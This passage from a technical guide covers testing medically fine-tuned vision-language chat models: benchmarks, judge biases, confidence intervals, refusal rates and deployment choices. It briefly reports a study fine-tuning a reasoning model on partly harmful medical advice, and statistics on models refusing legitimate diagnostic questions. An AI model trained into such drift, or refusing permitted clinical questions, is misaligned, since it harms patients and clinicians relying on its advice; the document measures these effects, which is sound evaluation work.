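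Changing the weights of the two scores only moves the point at which this happens. A safer rule is to reject any answer with a missing or invented finding before comparing style. If $m$ is 1 when all the required findings are correct and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the style score, the reward is $r = m \cdot s$. The terse answer then gets 3 and the friendly one gets 0. The equivalent for DPO is to compare style only in pairs where both answers are medically correct, and to add separate pairs in which the rejected answer contains a medical error.

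## Testing the model and deciding whether to use it

Any of these remedies can raise one score while lowering another, so a developer has to measure conversational ability and medical accuracy separately, before and after training. The original chat model may turn out to be the better choice, since medical fine-tuning does not always improve medical accuracy.

### A test procedure

Much of the work comes before training:

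1. Collect the test questions and freeze them. Put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, never in both. Divide the test set into a development part and a final part.
2. Write down the smallest medical gain that would justify the project and the largest acceptable loss on each conversational test.
3. Run the original chat model on the development part twice, with different random seeds.
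4. During training, run every saved checkpoint on the development part under the same conditions as the original: the same image resolution, system prompt, sampling settings and length limit.
5. Choose a checkpoint, then run it and the original once on the final part.

Even published test sets can overlap with their training data. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) had to clean up VQA-RAD before using it because some of its test questions also appeared in its training portion.

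Running the same model twice shows how much scores vary by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Without a null test, a developer may mistake chance variation for forgetting.

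Two results from Kaplan's safety experiments are useful here. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two had clearly shifted. Kaplan also fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, part of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A medical model might similarly follow formats only when it reasons first, so a developer should test it with reasoning on and off if the hospital may turn reasoning off to save time.

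Separate scores make a loss easier to find. The table uses the invented X-ray of the woman with pneumonia and a small effusion.

| Score | Sample request | How to grade the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Format compliance | List the findings as JSON | A program checks the structure |
| Multi-turn | After the findings: "Is it worse than last week?" | A checklist: the reply asks for the earlier image |
| Length and tone | Explain the result to the patient in two sentences | A program counts sentences, and a person or judge rates the tone |
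| General chat | Describe a holiday photograph, then shorten the description | Blind comparison with the original model's reply |
| Medical accuracy | Which findings are present? | Comparison with the radiologist's findings, whatever the format |
| Refusals | Does this image show pneumonia? | Counted separately from wrong answers |

MedIF-Bench, IFEval and HealthBench cover parts of this list. For follow-up questions about images, a developer will mostly have to write new tests.

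### MT-Bench and its limits

MT-Bench is a useful example of such a test because the second request in each conversation depends on the first reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes its 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, role play and mathematics. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with A. An LLM judge grades the replies. When GPT-4 was the judge, its preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

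MT-Bench has no images. Its conversations end after the second reply, so it cannot show whether a model still obeys a length limit set five messages earlier. It also has only 80 questions. If the scores for single questions have a standard deviation of two points, the average is uncertain by about 0.44 points either way, which is more than many of the differences reported for fine-tuned models.

The judge can also miss errors. In 20 trials with mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times without a reference solution and three times with one. An LLM judge of medical replies should therefore have the radiologist's findings. Zheng and colleagues also warn that scores for single answers may shift when the judge changes, so the same version of the same judge should score both the original and medical models.

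### Simulated consultations in 3MDBench

*3MDBench* (Sviridov, Miftakhova and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real consultation about an image. It has 3,013 cases covering 34 diagnoses, with images of conditions such as skin, eye and throat disease. A language model plays the patient. It is given the symptoms but not the diagnosis, and it opens with the image and one basic complaint. The model under test plays the doctor and must find the other symptoms, name the diagnosis and give advice, all within 28 messages. A third model scores the conversation on eight criteria, including whether the doctor asked about medical history and explained the conclusion.

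One comparison measures how well a model asks for missing information. GPT-4o-mini, a general commercial model, had a diagnostic F1 score of 50.4 when it saw only the image and the basic complaint. It scored 66.8 when it received all the symptoms at once, and 54.2 when it had to ask for them. The share of the possible gain that it achieved by asking was

$$\frac{54.2-50.4}{66.8-50.4} \approx 0.23$$

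A medical model could get better at diagnosing from complete information and still have a share near zero because it had stopped asking useful questions. Comparing this share before and after fine-tuning would reveal that loss.

A model's diagnostic accuracy can improve while the quality of its consultations gets worse. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned privately during the conversation, its F1 score rose to 56.9, but its scores for diagnostic and treatment plans fell from about 0.9 to 0.78. Conversations were also about four turns shorter when the simulated patient gave short, passive answers, and the doctor models rarely asked more questions to make up for this.

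Sviridov and colleagues tested only general models, so their results do not measure how medical fine-tuning affects a consultation. The simulated patient was a small Llama model, and only 65% of its replies were relevant to what the doctor had said. Agreement between the grading model and people was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.48 among people. Most marks for courtesy were above 0.9, so the test would reveal only a large decline in courtesy.

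### Prompts and chat templates

A chat template adds the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. If the test uses a different template from training, the model may ignore instructions or keep generating text after its answer is complete, which looks like forgetting. The simplest check is to print the exact text that reaches the model and compare it with a training example.

BioMedGPT-LM-7B, a text-only medical model built from a Llama 2 chat model, shows that a score can be misleading. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, the extended version of Jeong and colleagues' study, reports that it did worse than the chat model on all eight sets of questions about clinical notes. It often refused to answer or wrote irrelevant text. When the researchers restricted both models to the permitted answers, BioMedGPT-LM-7B did better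 on four sets and worse on three. They attribute part of the problem to missing details about how its developers intended people to prompt it.

The choice of prompt can also create a false gain. Clinical-Camel-70B, another text-only medical model, won none of its comparisons on medical knowledge and lost 36.4% of them when each model had its own best prompt and three worked examples. When both models received the prompt and examples that suited Clinical-Camel-70B, it won 54.5% and lost none. On one of the tests, the two models' best prompts differed mainly in the symbols around the words "Question" and "Answer".

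A developer should first test both models with the system prompt that the hospital will use. If the medical model does worse, the developer can try the same number of alternative prompts for each model on the development questions. If a different prompt closes the gap, the developer can switch to it, which takes much less work than retraining.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same. This works for a judge that is equally strict with every answer, but not for one that likes long answers if fine-tuning has changed their length. Let $\Delta Q$ be the real change in quality, $\Delta \ell$ the change in length and $b$ the judge's bonus for each extra word. The change in score is then

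$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + b\,\Delta \ell$$

If answers earn a bonus of half a point per 100 words, a model whose answers grow from 150 to 350 words gains a full point without improving, and a model that has learned to be suitably brief appears to have got worse.

Judges differ in how much they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of text answers in which one was a longer version of the other, and subtracted the share of choices for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with Markdown headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while people chose it 57% of the time.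 A medical model trained on plain reports could therefore lose a comparison because of how its answers are formatted.

Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the same list to each. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 chose the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. These are not the newest judges, so a developer should run this "repetitive list" test, which is easy to reproduce, on whichever judge they use.

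The order of the answers had almost no effect on Soumik's judges, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that some judges that also see images are sensitive to order, and that such judges are affected even more by length. The safest approach is to show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Removing the formatting from both answers and reporting their average lengths also helps. People should still read a sample, since even the best combination of judge and method in Soumik's study agreed with human verdicts only 71% of the time.

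### Error bars

A score on a fixed set of questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all similar questions. If a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent answers pass, the formulas in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, give the standard error and the 95% interval:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

Lingshu-7B's format compliance was 80.4% on 900 items. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.804 \times 0.196 / 900} = 0.0132$, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77.8% to 83.0%. Its original chat model scored 99.8%, so chance cannot explain the loss. ClinFusion-8B fell only from 98.9% to 98.1%. The uncertainty of that difference is about plus or minus 1.1 points, so the model may have lost nothing.

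The intervals are wider for individual categories within a test. A score of 80% on a category with 100 items has an interval of plus or minus 7.8 points. The formula is also inaccurate for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that never fails in 100 conversations may still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller gives the example of 250 school mathematics questions, each asked in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but the correct value was 1.62. The same problem arises with several questions about one patient's X-ray or several turns of one conversation. The developer should then calculate the standard error by treating each patient or conversation as the independent unit.

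Sampling several replies to each question removes some of the noise from the score. In Miller's example, two replies per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also adds noise. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

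### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, a paired comparison uses the difference between their scores on each question. Some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and taking the difference cancels this shared difficulty. Comparing the two average scores as if they came from separate tests would count it as noise.

In this invented example, an original chat model and its medical version each complete the same 400 two-turn conversations about images.

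| | Medical model passes | Medical model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 310 | 34 | 344 |
| Original fails | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Total | 326 | 74 | 400 |

The original passes 86.0% and the medical model 81.5%, a loss of 4.5 points. Treated as separate tests, the scores give an interval for the change of −9.6 to +0.6 points, which includes zero. For the paired comparison, let $b = 34$ be the conversations that only the original passes and $c = 16$ those that only the medical model passes:

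$$\frac{c-b}{n} = -0.045, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.0175$$

The interval is now −7.9 to −1.1 points, so the loss is probably real. Both calculations use the same answers, but only the second treats them as pairs.

Averaging repeated answers to each question can further narrow the confidence interval for a paired difference. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error for a paired difference of about 4 points without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

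If the largest acceptable loss is three points, the model should pass only when the whole interval lies above −3. It is not enough for the interval to include zero, because the model may still have lost ability. In the invented example, the two models get different results on one conversation in eight. At that rate, narrowing the interval to plus or minus two points would take about 1,200 conversations.

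### How much medical accuracy training adds

Medical fine-tuning has often improved models less than developers reported. In 2024, Jeong and colleagues compared seven text-only medical models and two medical vision-language models with the base models they came from. They chose the best prompt for each model and tested whether each difference could be due to chance. With three worked examples in the prompt, the text-only medical models did better than their base models in 12.1% of the comparisons, tied in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

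The extended version covers ten text-only models and the same two vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo. Without worked examples, the two vision-language models won 6.3% of their comparisons on image questions, tied in 75.0% and lost 18.8%. When the researchers chose prompts to suit only the medical models and did not account for chance, the apparent win rate was 62.5%. Five of the eight sets of image questions had only 25 test items each, so some ties may be real differences that the tests were too small to detect. Both models date from 2023.

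Newer medical models do better. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested medical models including Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B. The medical models, used as released, were about 7 points more accurate on image questions than general models of the same families (95% interval 1 to 12).

The same study has the best evidence that light fine-tuning of a general model helps. Zhong and colleagues trained the projector and a LoRA adapter on the training portion of each question set. The general models then scored about 9 points higher than the medical models as released (3 to 14), although the two groups largely overlapped in the Gemma family. On unfamiliar types of image, the general models scored about 6 points higher even when the medical models received the same light training (0 to 11).

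Only the general models had been trained on the task, so their 9-point advantage does not show that broad medical training is useless. The comparison still reflects a choice many hospitals face, between using a ready-made medical model and adapting a general one to local data. The study scored only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how the adaptation affected conversation. Training on such short answers is also the kind most likely to damage conversational ability.

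### Refusals and small changes in wording

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results of medical vision-language models depend on the wording of the question. It compared LLaVA with LLaVA-Med and Gemma with MedGemma on four tasks, covering brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and breast cancer tissue. Each task had 100 images and six versions of the question, with and without the instruction "Answer in one word". GPT-5.1 sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and refused, counting replies too vague to classify as refused. The table shows average percentages across the four tasks.

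| Model | One-word answers: correct | One-word answers: refused | Free answers: correct | Free answers: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45 | 22 | 45 | 20 |
| MedGemma | 68 | 1 | 36 | 38 |
| LLaVA | 58 | 0 | 17 | 72 |
| LLaVA-Med | 52 | 0 | 47 | 11 |

MedGemma refused far less often than Gemma when giving one-word answers, but almost twice as often when giving free-form answers, where it also gave fewer correct ones. A developer who tested only one of these settings would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. In the LLaVA pair, by contrast, the medical model refused much less often with free-form answers.

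Whether a refusal is a fault can depend on who is asking. Declining to rule out melanoma from a photograph may be appropriate when a patient asks, but the same reply is unhelpful to a dermatologist. Clinicians should therefore read a sample of the refusals before anyone counts them as lost conversational ability.

Even the order of the options affected MedGemma's accuracy. It answered 56% of the pneumonia questions correctly when "Pneumonia" was option A and 75% when "Pneumonia" was option B. LLaVA-Med scored exactly 50% with every version of the question. Half of the images showed pneumonia, so the model probably gave the same answer for every image.

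The medical gains were uneven too. On brain tumours, MedGemma had a higher F1 score than Gemma (83 against 70), but LLaVA-Med scored lower than LLaVA (25 against 66). Most of the models were near chance on skin cancer and breast tissue. McLaughlin and colleagues also had the models describe each image freely, then asked GPT-5.1 for a diagnosis based only on the description. This raised Gemma's F1 score on skin cancer by 23 points but did little for breast tissue. This check can help a developer tell whether a model missed a finding or only failed to state it in the required form.

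### Weighing the loss against the gain

If answers go straight into hospital software, an answer is usable only when both its content and its format are right:

$$P(\text{usable}) = P(\text{correct}) \times P(\text{right format} \mid \text{correct})$$

Suppose the original chat model answers 70% of questions correctly and formats 99% of those correct answers properly. About 69% of its answers are then usable, meaning both correct and properly formatted. If a medical version answers 78% correctly but formats only 80% of those answers properly, about 62% of its answers are usable, seven percentage points fewer than the original despite an eight-point gain in accuracy. To match the original, the medical version would need to format about 89% of its correct answers properly.

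This calculation gives all failures equal weight, even though software can detect a broken JSON object and request another answer but cannot detect a missed effusion. Separate minimum scores for medicine and conversation are therefore safer than one combined score. The minimums should depend on how the model will be used. A model that only drafts reports for radiologists can lose most of its ability to make small talk without harm, while one that explains results to patients has to handle follow-up questions.

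If the medical gain is too small or could be due to chance, the developer should keep the original chat model. If the gain is real but the fine-tuned model fails a conversational test, the developer has three main choices.

### Retraining with another remedy

Retraining keeps all the abilities in one model, which is the simplest setup to run. The separate scores can help in choosing a remedy. If only format compliance fell, the training data probably needs more varied formats. If every conversational score fell, merging with the original model or lowering the learning rate is a quick first step. If the replies are accurate but too long, preference training is a better fit.

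The disadvantage is that this may take many rounds. Each round takes computing time, and each use of the final test questions makes it more likely that a model passes by luck, so a developer who has already used them needs new ones for the next candidate. If several remedies fail in the same way, the medical data is probably too narrow, and more training on it is unlikely to help.

### A detachable adapter

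A developer who trained with LoRA can keep the adapter separate and switch it on only for medical tasks. Switching it off brings back the original chat model with its conversational ability intact, provided the developer also restores the original projector and image encoder if training changed them. One copy of the large model can also serve several departments with different adapters.

A switchable adapter does not help when a user needs medical and conversational ability at once. During a conversation about an X-ray, the adapter is on, so any conversational problems it introduced are present too. The system also needs a way to decide when to switch. A follow-up such as "Should I be worried?" contains no medical term, so a simple rule might turn the adapter off even though the answer depends on the image. After each switch, the model also has to process the conversation again, because its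 stored internal states were computed with different weights.

One way to preserve conversational ability is to use the adapter once, to write a list of findings, and then switch it off and let the original model discuss them. The original model might still contradict the findings when it processes the image itself, so the test set should include conversations that start with the adapter on and continue after it is switched off.

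### An unchanged chat model with a specialist tool

The third choice is to leave the chat model unchanged and let it call a specialist model. Sviridov and colleagues tested a simple version. They trained an image classifier on 2,424 images of the same 34 diagnoses and inserted its three most likely answers into GPT-4o-mini's prompt. The F1 score rose from 56.9 to 70.3, higher than the classifier's score alone. Scores for courtesy and respect stayed at 0.98 or above.

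This works even with commercial models whose weights are unavailable. The hospital can test, update or replace the specialist without retraining the chat model, so updating the specialist cannot cause catastrophic forgetting in the chat model.

But the combined system can fail in new ways. A classifier limited to 34 diagnoses will still suggest three of them when the patient has a condition outside that list. The chat model may repeat a wrong suggestion in convincing language or reject a correct one. The labels also leave out details such as which lung is affected or how large an effusion is, so a specialist model that returns a full description would be more useful for follow-up questions. In this experiment, the prompt always included the classifier's suggestions, but a chat model that has to decide when to call the classifier may fail to call it.

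A developer should therefore test the whole system, including cases in which the tool gives a wrong answer or none at all. Adding components does not always improve results. When Zhong and colleagues had several copies of a model discuss each case, the gains were small and inconsistent, and the older LLaVA models lost track of the long conversations and became less accurate.
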